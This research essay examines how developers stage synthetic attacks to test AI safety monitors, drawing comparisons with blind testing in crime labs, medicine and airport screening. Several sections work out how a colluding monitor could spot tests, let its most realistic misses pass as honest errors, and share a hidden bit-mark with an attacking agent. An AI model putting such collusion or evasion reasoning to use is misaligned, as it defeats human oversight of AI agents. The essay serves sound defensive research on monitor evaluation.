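Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the loss by having judge models rate how closely each audit followed its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, critique refinement lowered the rating from 0.88 to 0.73. In one scenario, the model operates a monitoring system at a power station and finds evidence that managers are hiding excess emissions. In the original audit, a director orders it to stand down an hour before a falsified report goes to the regulator, and the model raises an alarm anyway. The refined audit is more believable, but no falsified report is due, no emissions limit has been exceeded and a manager is available to talk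 to, so the situation meant to test the model never arises.

To find out why GPT-5.5's audits drifted so far, the researchers replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Only replacing the critic helped. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's purpose in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The loss of content doesn't explain the whole gain in realism, because win rates for all four models also improved in scenarios where the audits followed their instructions about as well as before.

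If rewriting removes the harmful content from some synthetic attacks, it distorts a monitor's measured catch rate. Suppose rewriting has made a fifth of the attacks harmless. A monitor that catches 95% of real harm and raises few false alarms would then flag only about 76% of the set. A developer who didn't check the transcripts would count the harmless ones as missed attacks.

Storf and colleagues guard against this by giving a separate model a description of the misdeed the transcript should contain and having it check that the misdeed is still there. Checking for a known misdeed is much easier than finding an unknown one, so this model can confirm attacks that a monitor might miss. For code, testers can also run the program to see whether the planted flaw works.

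Some attacks remain harmful when made more lifelike but become harder to notice. Anthropic's changes to Petri placed temptations later in the session and among more routine material, and some tested models overlooked them. If testers do the same with attacks, an honest monitor may catch fewer of them. The lower catch rate is a fault in the test only if the attacks are now subtler than genuine ones, which testers can't check directly. Until that changes, testers could report results at several levels of subtlety.

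### Fitting the attacks to one judge

Repeated rewriting removes the cues that the judge in the loop notices, but it may leave others. In the earlier study of office meetings, Claude accepted drafts that Gemini consistently recognised as synthetic. Critique refinement has the same weakness, because copies of the tested model criticise the drafts, choose between them and make the judgments behind the final win rate. A high win rate could therefore partly reflect preferences that a different monitor wouldn't share.

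Selecting the highest-scoring attempt can also inflate the score, because some attempts score well by luck. Ahlqvist and colleagues scored several attempts at each audit and kept the most realistic one. When they used the same comparisons to choose and to score the attempts, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 25.8%. When they scored the chosen attempts on different comparisons, it fell to 17.6%. For Opus 4.8 it fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, which was no better than an ordinary audit.

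The same thing would happen to testers who make 1,000 synthetic attacks, keep the 100 that look most real to a detector, and report how well those 100 fool that same detector. They need to set aside real transcripts and at least one detector that play no part in making or choosing the attacks. A classifier trained on the finished set is a good choice because it can learn cues that all the models in the loop missed. But it has to be trained to tell the set apart from something other than ordinary harmless work, or it will learn to detect harm instead.

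For edited transcripts, testers can partly solve this problem by making harmless edits too. They could replace some ordinary steps in real sessions with other ordinary steps, using the same method as for the attacks, and have a classifier try to tell the edited sessions from untouched ones. Because the edits are harmless, the classifier can't rely on signs of harm, so any success must come from the editing. This test would expose problems in style and consistency, but it wouldn't catch a misdeed that a real agent would never choose.

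### Asking a possibly colluding model what looks real

The developer's most direct option is to use copies of the monitor as critics, since no other critic is a better guide to what the monitor finds suspicious. But if the monitor might collude, its copies might too. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the tested model influence over its own test. They saw no sign that any model tried to exploit this, and they expect that testers could discover such attempts at current and near-future capability levels, but they didn't investigate the risk.

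A dishonest critic could call a flawed draft realistic and leave the flaw as a cue for the monitor. It could also favour drafts with some harmless-looking feature. Suppose half of all drafts and half of all genuine attacks have this feature by chance. If the critic chose from four independent drafts and picked one with the feature whenever one was available, the feature would appear in 94% of synthetic attacks but only 50% of genuine ones, even though every draft looked ordinary.

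Written advice from copies of the monitor is less of a problem than letting them choose between drafts, because testers can read the advice and reject what makes no sense, but have little to check when a copy picks one of two plausible drafts. Testers could therefore let the copies suggest improvements, then have another model choose between acceptable versions or pick one at random.

Testers could also use critics from a different developer. STRIDE already divides the work between a Gemini model and a Claude model, and critique refinement used Opus 4.8 as the critic for GPT-5.5. Such a critic is less likely to share hidden aims with the monitor, but it may also miss cues that only the monitor's model family notices. Using several critics from different developers reduces both risks but costs more. If the critics disagree sharply about which attacks look real, testers have reason to examine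 the attacks more closely.

### Comparing the methods

Real records provide the most convincing setting. The other methods mainly help testers improve what they add to those records, or stage sessions that have no real counterpart.

| Method | Cues it reduces | Main result | Main costs | Use in a test of a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code | Invented or overly tidy surroundings | Win rate up from 4.6% to 32.8% | Collecting materials; slightly more inconsistent tool results | Sessions that testers have to stage |
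| DISH | Imitated harness | Win rate up from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6; 3% or less for four other models | Covers only coding agents | Staged coding sessions |
| Deployment simulation and LURE | Implausible tasks and surroundings | In deployment simulation, models suspected a test about as often as in real use | Access to private records; errors where the real record ends | Starting point for edited attacks, which still have a seam |
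| Petri's realism filter | Obvious slips by the simulator | Evaluation awareness down by a median of 37.2% on Claude models | Leaves task cues in place | First check on fabricated steps |
| STRIDE | Contradictions and artificial detail across a transcript | Chosen monitor scored 0.866 out of 1 on more realistic sessions | Can delete the misdeed, or leave its realism unchecked | Complete synthetic transcripts |
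| Critique refinement | Whatever the critic notices | Win rates of 6% to 26%, up from 1% to 14% | About 31 calls per action; lost content; possible collusion by the critic | Improving the inserted steps |

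## Can a large number of tests make up for imperfect ones?

Even the best of these methods produced transcripts that current models could usually recognise as staged. A developer might compensate by running many tests. The forum participants mentioned earlier relied on both a large number of tests and indistinguishable fakes, so it remains unclear how far more tests can make up for less realistic ones.

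### The base-rate argument

The reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. For a transcript *x* that contains an attack,

odds that it is genuine = (genuine attacks ÷ tests) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of that transcript among genuine and synthetic attacks. With 999 tests for every genuine attack, the odds start at 1 to 999. The evidence in the transcript must favour "genuine" by 999 to 1 before the odds are even.

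The colluding monitor in the earlier example falls far short of this. To that monitor, 95% of genuine attacks and 5% of synthetic ones look real, so looking real multiplies the odds that an attack is genuine by 19. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 50 tests would look real to it, along with at most one genuine attack, so a real-looking attack has about a 1 in 54 chance of being genuine. Under the total variation bound, a test score guarantees almost nothing about this monitor, yet the monitor has little reason to act on its own judgement that an attack is real.

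*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the same effect in detectors of AI-written essays. If a detector correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones, but only 1% of essays are AI-written, then only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written.

The earlier formula for the error in a catch rate includes *s*, the chance that the monitor takes a synthetic attack for a test, and *g*, the chance that it mistakes a genuine attack for one. Making tests more realistic lowers *s*, and running more of them raises *g*. If both are close to 1, the difference between them is close to 0.

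The number of tests this requires depends on how rare genuine attacks are. If one transcript in 100,000 contains a genuine attack, the developer must put a test in about 1% of transcripts. If one in 1,000 does, the developer needs about as many tests as there are ordinary transcripts. The ratio of tests to genuine attacks can also drop sharply for a short time. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined the same attack, so a developer who ran 1,000 tests on such a day would have fewer than two for each attacking agent.

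### Does the monitor believe it is probably in a test?

A monitor can't count the tests it has passed through, so it has to learn the ratio from its training or rely on what the developer tells it. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Elga considers an extreme version of this situation, in which Dr. Evil learns that somebody has created a duplicate of him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original. If the duplicate will suffer for misbehaving, the original therefore also has a reason to behave.

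In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that principles like Elga's usually involve confusing risk with uncertainty. People know the probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. A monitor faces both. The developer can tell it how many tests there are, but nobody knows how many genuine attacks there are, so "999 to 1" is partly a guess. The monitor might also doubt what the developer tells it.

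There is little evidence about what current models assume. Williams and colleagues found signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in real use, so the models evidently don't usually say during ordinary work that they suspect it is all a test. But ordinary work rarely contains an apparent attack, and a model could believe this without saying so.

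### How weak cues add up

A monitor can reach the likelihood ratio of 999 even if each cue is weak, because a transcript can contain many cues. The likelihood ratios of independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. The monitor reaches 999 once those logarithms total 6.9 nats.

In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) used a small OpenAI model to generate 10,000 synthetic student course reviews. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether reviews were real or synthetic, then repeated the test with 150 real and 150 synthetic sentences, shown one at a time.

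| Text | Share that the judge called synthetic |
|---|---|
| Single real sentences | About 15% |
| Single synthetic sentences | 37% |
| Whole real reviews | 15% |
| Whole synthetic reviews | 97% |

Its accuracy was 60% on sentences and 93% on whole reviews. A sentence that the judge accepts is weak evidence of a real source, worth log(0.85/0.63) ≈ 0.30 nats. A sentence that it calls synthetic counts for more in the other direction, log(0.15/0.37) ≈ −0.90 nats. Since the judge accepts 85% of real sentences, a real sentence yields on average

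0.85 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.90 ≈ 0.12 nats.

At that rate, it takes about 58 independent sentences on average to reach 6.9 nats, or around 700 words at a median of about 12 words per sentence. Only about half of real texts would have reached the threshold by then. Reaching it in 95% of them takes about 125 sentences.

Making tests more realistic helps a developer more than running more of them. Running ten times as many tests raises the threshold by only 2.3 nats, which a monitor can make up by reading another 19 sentences. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that the number of samples a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance for one sample. Halving that distance for each sentence would therefore make a monitor read about four times as many sentences.

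### Why the sum could be wrong

The calculation ignores the earlier objection by Sadasivan and colleagues that a document's sentences aren't independent. If a writer is formal throughout, the tenth formal sentence adds little evidence beyond the first. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a version of the sample-size result that sorts dependent samples into independent groups. If sentences came in groups of five that always received the same verdict, the monitor would need 290 sentences instead of 58.

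Dependence between sentences can also help the monitor, because some cues appear only when sentences are read together. By the same calculation, the judge's verdict on a whole real review is worth about 2.7 nats, while separate verdicts on its roughly nine sentences would total only about 1.1. Three independent reviews, about 300 words in all, would then be enough.

One cue of this kind was the mixture of opinions. Among synthetic reviews that covered several aspects of a course, only 22% were equally positive or negative about all of them, compared with 50% to 72% in three collections of real feedback. This difference can't be seen in a single sentence, although Aperstein and Apartsin attribute the judge's success to accumulated style. As a control, they assembled documents from real sentences by different reviewers of the same course. The judge labeled only 19% of these as synthetic, so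 it wasn't simply reacting to disjointed text.

*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports a theoretical estimate that about 500 words should be enough for detection even when the distance between human and machine text is very small. No single length is enough for every distance, because the required length grows without limit as the distance shrinks. Schnell adds that a longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but doesn't necessarily make it better.

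Agent transcripts are long enough to pass any of these thresholds, and those from the Hugging Face incident often ran to millions of tokens. But text provides evidence only where synthetic and genuine attacks differ. If testers invent a whole session, each sentence may contain a cue. If they edit three sentences into real work, the wording provides about 0.4 nats of evidence at the rate for course reviews, far below 6.9. The unedited steps add evidence only if a genuine attack would have changed them too, for example because the agent prepared for it.

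This rate may not apply to honeypot attacks. People wrote the real course reviews, but an AI model writes the genuine attacks and usually the synthetic ones too, so the evidence per sentence could be much lower.

### What errors cost each side

Even odds are the right threshold only for a monitor that would gain as much from a successful attack as it would lose by exposing itself. Let *B* be the value it places on letting a genuine attack through, and *C* its loss if it lets a test through and the developer concludes that it is colluding. The monitor gains on average by letting an attack through if the odds that the attack is genuine exceed *C*/*B*. The table shows the evidence the monitor would need with 999 tests per genuine attack.

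| *C*/*B* | Likelihood ratio needed | Nats | Independent sentences, at 0.12 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99,900 | 11.5 | 97 |
| 1 | 999 | 6.9 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that values success 1,000 times as much as avoiding exposure needs hardly any evidence that an attack is genuine, so even 999 tests per genuine attack don't deter it.

*C* may also be smaller than it looks, because letting a test attack through exposes a monitor only if the developer can rule out an honest mistake. If an honest monitor overlooks 5% of attacks, it misses about 50 tests for every genuine attack, so a colluding monitor can let through its 50 most realistic tests without standing out. Testers can raise *C* by using attacks too blatant to overlook. The monitor would then have reason to report blatant attacks, but it could still let subtle ones through and appear to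 have missed them.

Every test adds work for the developer. By the earlier estimate, refining three edited steps takes 93 model calls, so running 999 tests for each genuine attack would take about 93,000 calls. Somebody also has to check that the attacks are still harmful. If the investigators didn't know which reports came from tests, a monitor that reported 95% of the tests would produce 949 false leads per genuine attack. Reviewing those leads would take 19 weeks at 50 transcripts a week, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers reviewed them.

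A log of tests solves most of that problem, because software can use it to remove reports of known tests before people see them. But if a report automatically stops the agent, each reported test also interrupts somebody's work. Testers can avoid this by giving the monitor a copy of the transcript and keeping its response from affecting the real session.

*Deception by Design* (2015) models a similar contest between a network's defender and an attacker who checks whether a computer is a honeypot. The attacker's checks sometimes mistake an ordinary computer for a honeypot, and the model assumes both sides know how reliable the checks are. But a developer doesn't know how well its monitor can recognise tests, and the monitor may not know either, because it isn't told afterwards which attacks were genuine. A monitor that overestimates its ability will let tests through and expose itself, while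 even a modest number of tests could deter one that underestimates its ability.

### A monitor that needs only one success

A monitor that doesn't care whether it gets caught is dangerous but easy to find. It has no reason to report test attacks, so it would fail the tests, and the developer could replace it before giving it real work. A patient monitor that cares about getting caught and needs to let only one attack through is harder to deal with.

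Such a monitor can report everything unless the evidence that an attack is genuine is overwhelming. Suppose it reports every transcript except those at least *k* times as likely under *P* as under *Q*. The unreported transcripts have a total probability of at most 1 under *P*, and therefore at most 1/*k* under *Q*. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), a paper on the statistics of clinical trials, calls this the universal bound. It holds even if an observer checks the evidence after each new observation, so it also covers a monitor that reads a transcript step by step and decides as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches *k*.

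With *k* = 100,000, the monitor would let through at most one test in 100,000. At 999 tests per genuine attack, the odds would be at least 100 to 1 that any attack it let through was genuine. Running many tests therefore protects the developer against a monitor's typical judgements, but not necessarily against its most confident ones.

The agent still limits what the monitor can gain by waiting. Suppose only one genuine attack in 100 contains enough evidence to convince the monitor that it is genuine. The monitor would report the other 99, and the first report would probably lead the developer to investigate the agent and stop it. An agent that can't tell which of its attacks will convince the monitor therefore takes a large risk by attacking.

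A deliberate mark would remove that risk. Each bit of the mark adds 0.69 nats. Ten bits produce a ratio of 1,024, enough for even odds against 999 tests, and 17 bits produce one above 100,000. For every tenfold increase in the number of tests, the agent needs only three or four more bits. If agent and monitor share such a mark, a large number of tests won't be enough to deter them.

### Deterring a monitor and measuring its catch rate

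A developer who runs 999 tests per genuine attack may lead a calculating monitor to report everything. That would make the monitor safer to use, but the developer couldn't verify it from the test score. Suppose the monitor lets an attack through only when the evidence favors its being genuine by at least 999 to 1, and reports everything else. By the universal bound, it lets through at most one test in 999, so it scores at least 99.9%. It could get that score while catching every genuine attack, or while catching none if every genuine attack contains that much evidence.

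Running more tests reduces only the sampling error, as with the two monitors that both scored 95. If a monitor reports all 999 test attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that its true catch rate on test attacks is above 99.7%, but knows no more about its catch rate on genuine ones.

By contrast, a hundred indistinguishable tests could measure a monitor's catch rate reasonably well even if they deterred nobody, because the monitor would miss the same share of tests as of genuine attacks.

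*Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* observes that attackers avoid honeypots, which could reveal their methods. It proposes making ordinary computers look like honeypots, which would deter attackers without measuring anything. Similarly, a developer could deter a monitor by convincing it that tests are common while running very few. The bluff would provide no data on what the monitor catches, and it would fail if the monitor learned the real number. The paper also reports experiments with distorted text in which people responded to subtle clues of deception.

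A good score doesn't show whether the monitor reports attacks because it is honest or because it expects most of them to be tests. In the first case, the developer can safely run fewer tests, but in the second, doing so would remove the monitor's reason to report.

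## How have other fields hidden test cases among real ones?

Crime laboratories, medical researchers and airports also mix fabricated cases into real work, and some have checked how often people recognise them or how realistic they look. People who handle real cases every day often notice signs of fabrication that the makers missed.

### Mock evidence in a crime laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know which cases are tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme of tests disguised as routine work, which the Houston Forensic Science Center began in 2015. The paper cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared tests.

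A quality division separate from the laboratory sections makes the mock cases. For a drink-driving case, its staff buy vials of blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's labels and put the vials in an ordinary police kit. They invent a name, a date of birth and a Texas driving licence number, and take a case number from the police records system. Then they hand in the kit at the police property room, like any other evidence. If a case needs a request for analysis, they put a real officer's name on it, with the officer's consent. They tell the officer about the test in case an analyst calls with questions.

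Some mock cases have a negative answer. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, 89 of the 317 blood samples submitted by July 2018 were negative, so the programme could also catch false positives.

By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases across all sections, and the laboratory had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily. The table leaves out 40 firearms cases in which the examiners knew about the check.

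| Section | Mock cases completed | Spotted by analysts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |

The zeros mean little, because even a true rate of 17% would produce no discoveries in 16 cases about one time in 20.

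Many of the cues were small, such as handwriting too neat for a police officer, fired evidence that looked "too clean", or a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Some tests were recognizable because of their links to other tests. Kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together, and two analysts working side by side noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. In one case, the record of who had handled the evidence listed the quality division. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

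The makers changed their methods in response. They wrote messily or with the wrong hand, studied how the property room packs evidence, and stopped giving similar drug samples to neighbouring analysts. Bought drug samples didn't look like street drugs, so the makers used seized drugs that the police were about to destroy. They got guns the same way, because examiners recognised the guns in the laboratory's own collection. The makers also had to imitate many packing and labelling mistakes, which Hundl and colleagues say suggests that police make far too many of them with real evidence. The totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether these changes lowered the discovery rate.

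The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each test they correctly identify and fines them $1 for a wrong call. They also have to explain what made them suspicious. Without a reward, an analyst who recognised a test might have kept quiet about it. But the reward also made analysts look harder for tests, so the rate without a reward may not be 5.9%. The results don't include how often analysts took real cases for tests, so the programme gives an estimate of *s* in the earlier formula but not of *g*.

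*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* predicts that the programme will yield an error rate for each discipline. That requires mock cases as difficult as real ones, but their makers don't always aim for that. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases. Examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match, but they called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive. The makers had deliberately chosen difficult comparisons, such as bullets from two guns of the same class, so the researchers warn that this rate may not apply to ordinary casework.

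### Actors who visit doctors

Medical researchers send trained actors to clinicians without saying when they will come. These unannounced standardised patients present the same symptoms and history at every visit, which lets researchers compare how different clinicians treat the same case.

Detection rates vary widely, partly because researchers measure them differently. For *Recognizing and Managing Depression in Primary Care* (1999), researchers told doctors about the visits three weeks after the last one and asked them to name or describe the actor who had posed as a patient. Doctors had detected 22.8% of the actors. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, which tested online doctors in China, reported a detection rate of 0 because no doctor voiced suspicion, but this measure would have missed a doctor who suspected something and said nothing.

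In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, researchers asked pharmacists to telephone whenever they suspected that a customer was a simulated patient, and to give the date and time of the visit and the drug dispensed, so that the researchers could check whether the suspicion was correct.

The detection rate also depends on the threshold, and can be several times as high when researchers count every visit that aroused any suspicion rather than only confident identifications. Many researchers don't report a rate at all. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) found no information on detection in 48 of 128 articles.

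Doctors may also recognise an actor too late to affect the care they give. In the depression study, most detections came at the end of the second visit or later. Similarly, a monitor that recognises a test only when asked may do so too late to affect its monitoring.

For monitors, it matters more whether doctors give different care when they detect a test patient. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004) sent actors posing as problem drinkers to 56 trainee doctors. The trainees detected the actor in 45 of 104 visits (43%) and scored substantially higher on those visits. The difference remained when the researchers compared visits to the same trainee, so it can't be due only to better doctors being better at spotting actors. The researchers conclude that lack of skill only partly explained the poor care,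 since the trainees did better when they knew they were being evaluated.

Some of the suspicion could have come from the questions themselves, because a trainee who asks more of them gives an actor more chances to slip up. Suspicion may also change fewer of a doctor's decisions for other conditions. When actors portrayed depression, highly suspicious doctors referred them to mental health specialists more often, but didn't clearly prescribe antidepressants differently.

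The trainees' main cues were that an actor "did not act like a drinker" or came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients. Trainees detected actors more often in inner-city clinics than in middle-class ones, so how convincing a performance is can depend on the clinic. Testers who insert the same attack into many transcripts should expect it to be more convincing in some than in others, and would miss this if they judged the attack on its own.

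### Weapons projected into X-ray images

Airport screeners seldom see a real weapon, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds images of weapons to some of the X-rays screeners check. This keeps screeners in practice and gives them feedback. Airports also use the share of projected weapons each screener catches to find those who need more training.

The system takes a stored X-ray image of a real weapon, chooses a position and angle for it in the image of a passenger's belongings, and merges the two images. It has to adjust the weapon's colour and brightness to suit its material and whatever it overlaps, and apply the same edge enhancement to both images.

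For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. The table shows the share of images that they rated as flawed on average.

| Problem | All images | Weapon in a bag | Weapon on loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
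| Unnatural position or angle | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Either | 34% | 8% | 65% |

A weapon in an unnatural position might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at 45 degrees among neatly packed clothes. In an unrealistic scenario, the image can be flawless, but the weapon is somewhere a terrorist wouldn't put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. On average, the screeners didn't rate the colour, size, resolution or edges of the weapon as unrealistic in any image. The weapons looked right because they came from real X-rays, and the problems came from where the system put them. Testers make the same mistake when they insert a convincing attack where an agent would have nothing to gain.

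The screeners knew that every image contained a projected weapon and could take their time, so the 34% isn't a recognition rate during work. Riz à Porta and colleagues also point out that there may be flaws that screeners can't consciously identify, and that screeners see real weapons too rarely to be sure what they look like on an X-ray.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected weapons. The researchers expect that they would catch a smaller share of real ones, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Their realism ratings give this some support. Among weapons in bags, screeners tended to miss those in more realistic scenarios more often, though the correlation between miss rate and lack of realism was weak (−0.29).

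Unrealistic images could have raised the score by at most about 6 points, given these figures. If screeners caught every one of the 34% that looked unrealistic, they must have caught 54 of the other 66 in every hundred, or about 82%, to reach 88% overall. An honest monitor's score could rise in the same way if something odd about a synthetic attack draws its attention to the harm.

The main evidence that these scores reflect real ability is that screeners who catch more projected weapons also do better on the certification test for their job. That supports using projected images to compare screeners, but it doesn't show how many weapons they would find in real bags. A stronger check would be to hide physical test weapons in bags and compare screeners' detection rates for those with their scores on projected images.

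Some airports could avoid many flaws in their test images by combining images of weapons and bags in advance and having people check the results. This works only where screeners can't see the real bag, since it wouldn't match the image. Similarly, if a monitor reads only a transcript, it can't compare the transcript with the project's files, so testers can prepare its tests in advance. But if the monitor can also open the files, it may find that a security flaw planted in the transcript is missing from them. Testers would then have to add the flaw to a copy of the files and give the monitor access to that copy.

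### Asking a monitor what it suspected

Testers of AI monitors can adopt the habit of recording suspicion after each test, and in one respect they can do it better than the other fields. Asking people about tests makes them more alert to later ones, whereas testers can put the question to a copy of the monitor's conversation and discard the copy afterwards. The routine could look like this:

1. Let the monitor finish its report and save it.
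2. In a copy of the conversation, ask how likely it is that the transcript was staged, and which details suggest so.
3. Ask the same about ordinary transcripts, including some in which an agent made a harmful mistake, to see how often the monitor suspects real work.
4. Check whether the details it names are real differences between the tests and ordinary work.
5. Correct those that are, and record the date so that later results show whether the correction helped.

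The third step supplies a false-alarm rate, which the Houston results lack. That rate only partly substitutes for the rate on genuine attacks, because nobody has a representative sample of those attacks. The fourth step guards against correct guesses made for the wrong reason, as with the gun that smelled familiar.

Testers can then compare the monitor's catch rates on tests it suspected and tests it didn't, much as Kahan and colleagues compared detected and undetected visits. If the colluding monitor from the earlier example answered truthfully, the comparison would show that it reported all 95 of the attacks it suspected and none of the five it took for genuine. Realistic attacks are often subtle too, so an honest monitor might show a smaller gap of the same kind. Five unsuspected attacks would be too few to tell the two monitors apart, so testers would need many more tests than they need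 for a single overall score.

The pharmacy researchers excluded detected visits from their results. Testers shouldn't simply discard attacks suspected of being tests, because they need to compare them with the attacks that passed as real. They should also report how many attacks are in each group, since a catch rate for the few that passed as real is weak evidence about the rest.

### Where the comparison breaks down

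The routine depends on truthful answers. In Houston, an analyst who keeps quiet about a test gives up a gift card and gains almost nothing. A colluding monitor, like the dishonest critic described earlier, would have a reason to hide the cues it uses, and admitting its suspicions could expose the pattern in its reports. Testers can use any real flaw a monitor names, whatever its motives, but they learn little if it claims to have suspected nothing, and should then put the same question to models from other developers.

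People who make test cases in other fields also have real examples to copy. Houston's staff can compare their test kits with real police kits and notice that their own handwriting is too neat, and an airport can X-ray a real gun. People testing an AI monitor can copy an agent's real work this way, but not a real attack.

The low rates at which people recognize test cases may not carry over to models. People get tired, forget details and overlook things when busy, and one analyst may miss a cue that another notices. Copies of one monitor are likely to respond to the same cue in much the same way. If every test contains a cue that the monitor can use, the recognition rate could be close to 100%, even if only a few human reviewers would notice the cue.

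Some cues that help people spot tests matter less for a monitor without memory. Analysts recognised guns they had handled before and compared samples with colleagues, but a monitor can't do either if it starts each transcript afresh and keeps no notes. However, a monitor could notice marks that people would miss. Neuman and colleagues marked some bullets with ultraviolet ink, which examiners wouldn't see, to keep track of which gun had fired each bullet. Like the message tags mentioned earlier, an identifier hidden in a transcript would be a poor equivalent, because the monitor reads every character it receives.

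Feedback also risks revealing how to spot the tests. Screeners learn immediately that a weapon was projected, and Houston's analysts learn when they correctly identify a test. If developers trained a monitor on its past results with the tests labelled, it could learn to recognise the testers' methods, and every copy would share that ability.

These fields differ from AI monitoring most in the motives of those being tested. An analyst or screener seldom gains from passing the tests and failing only on real cases. Kahan's trainees gave worse care when they hadn't recognised the actor, but nothing suggests that they wanted their real patients to come to harm, whereas a colluding monitor would let genuine attacks through on purpose.
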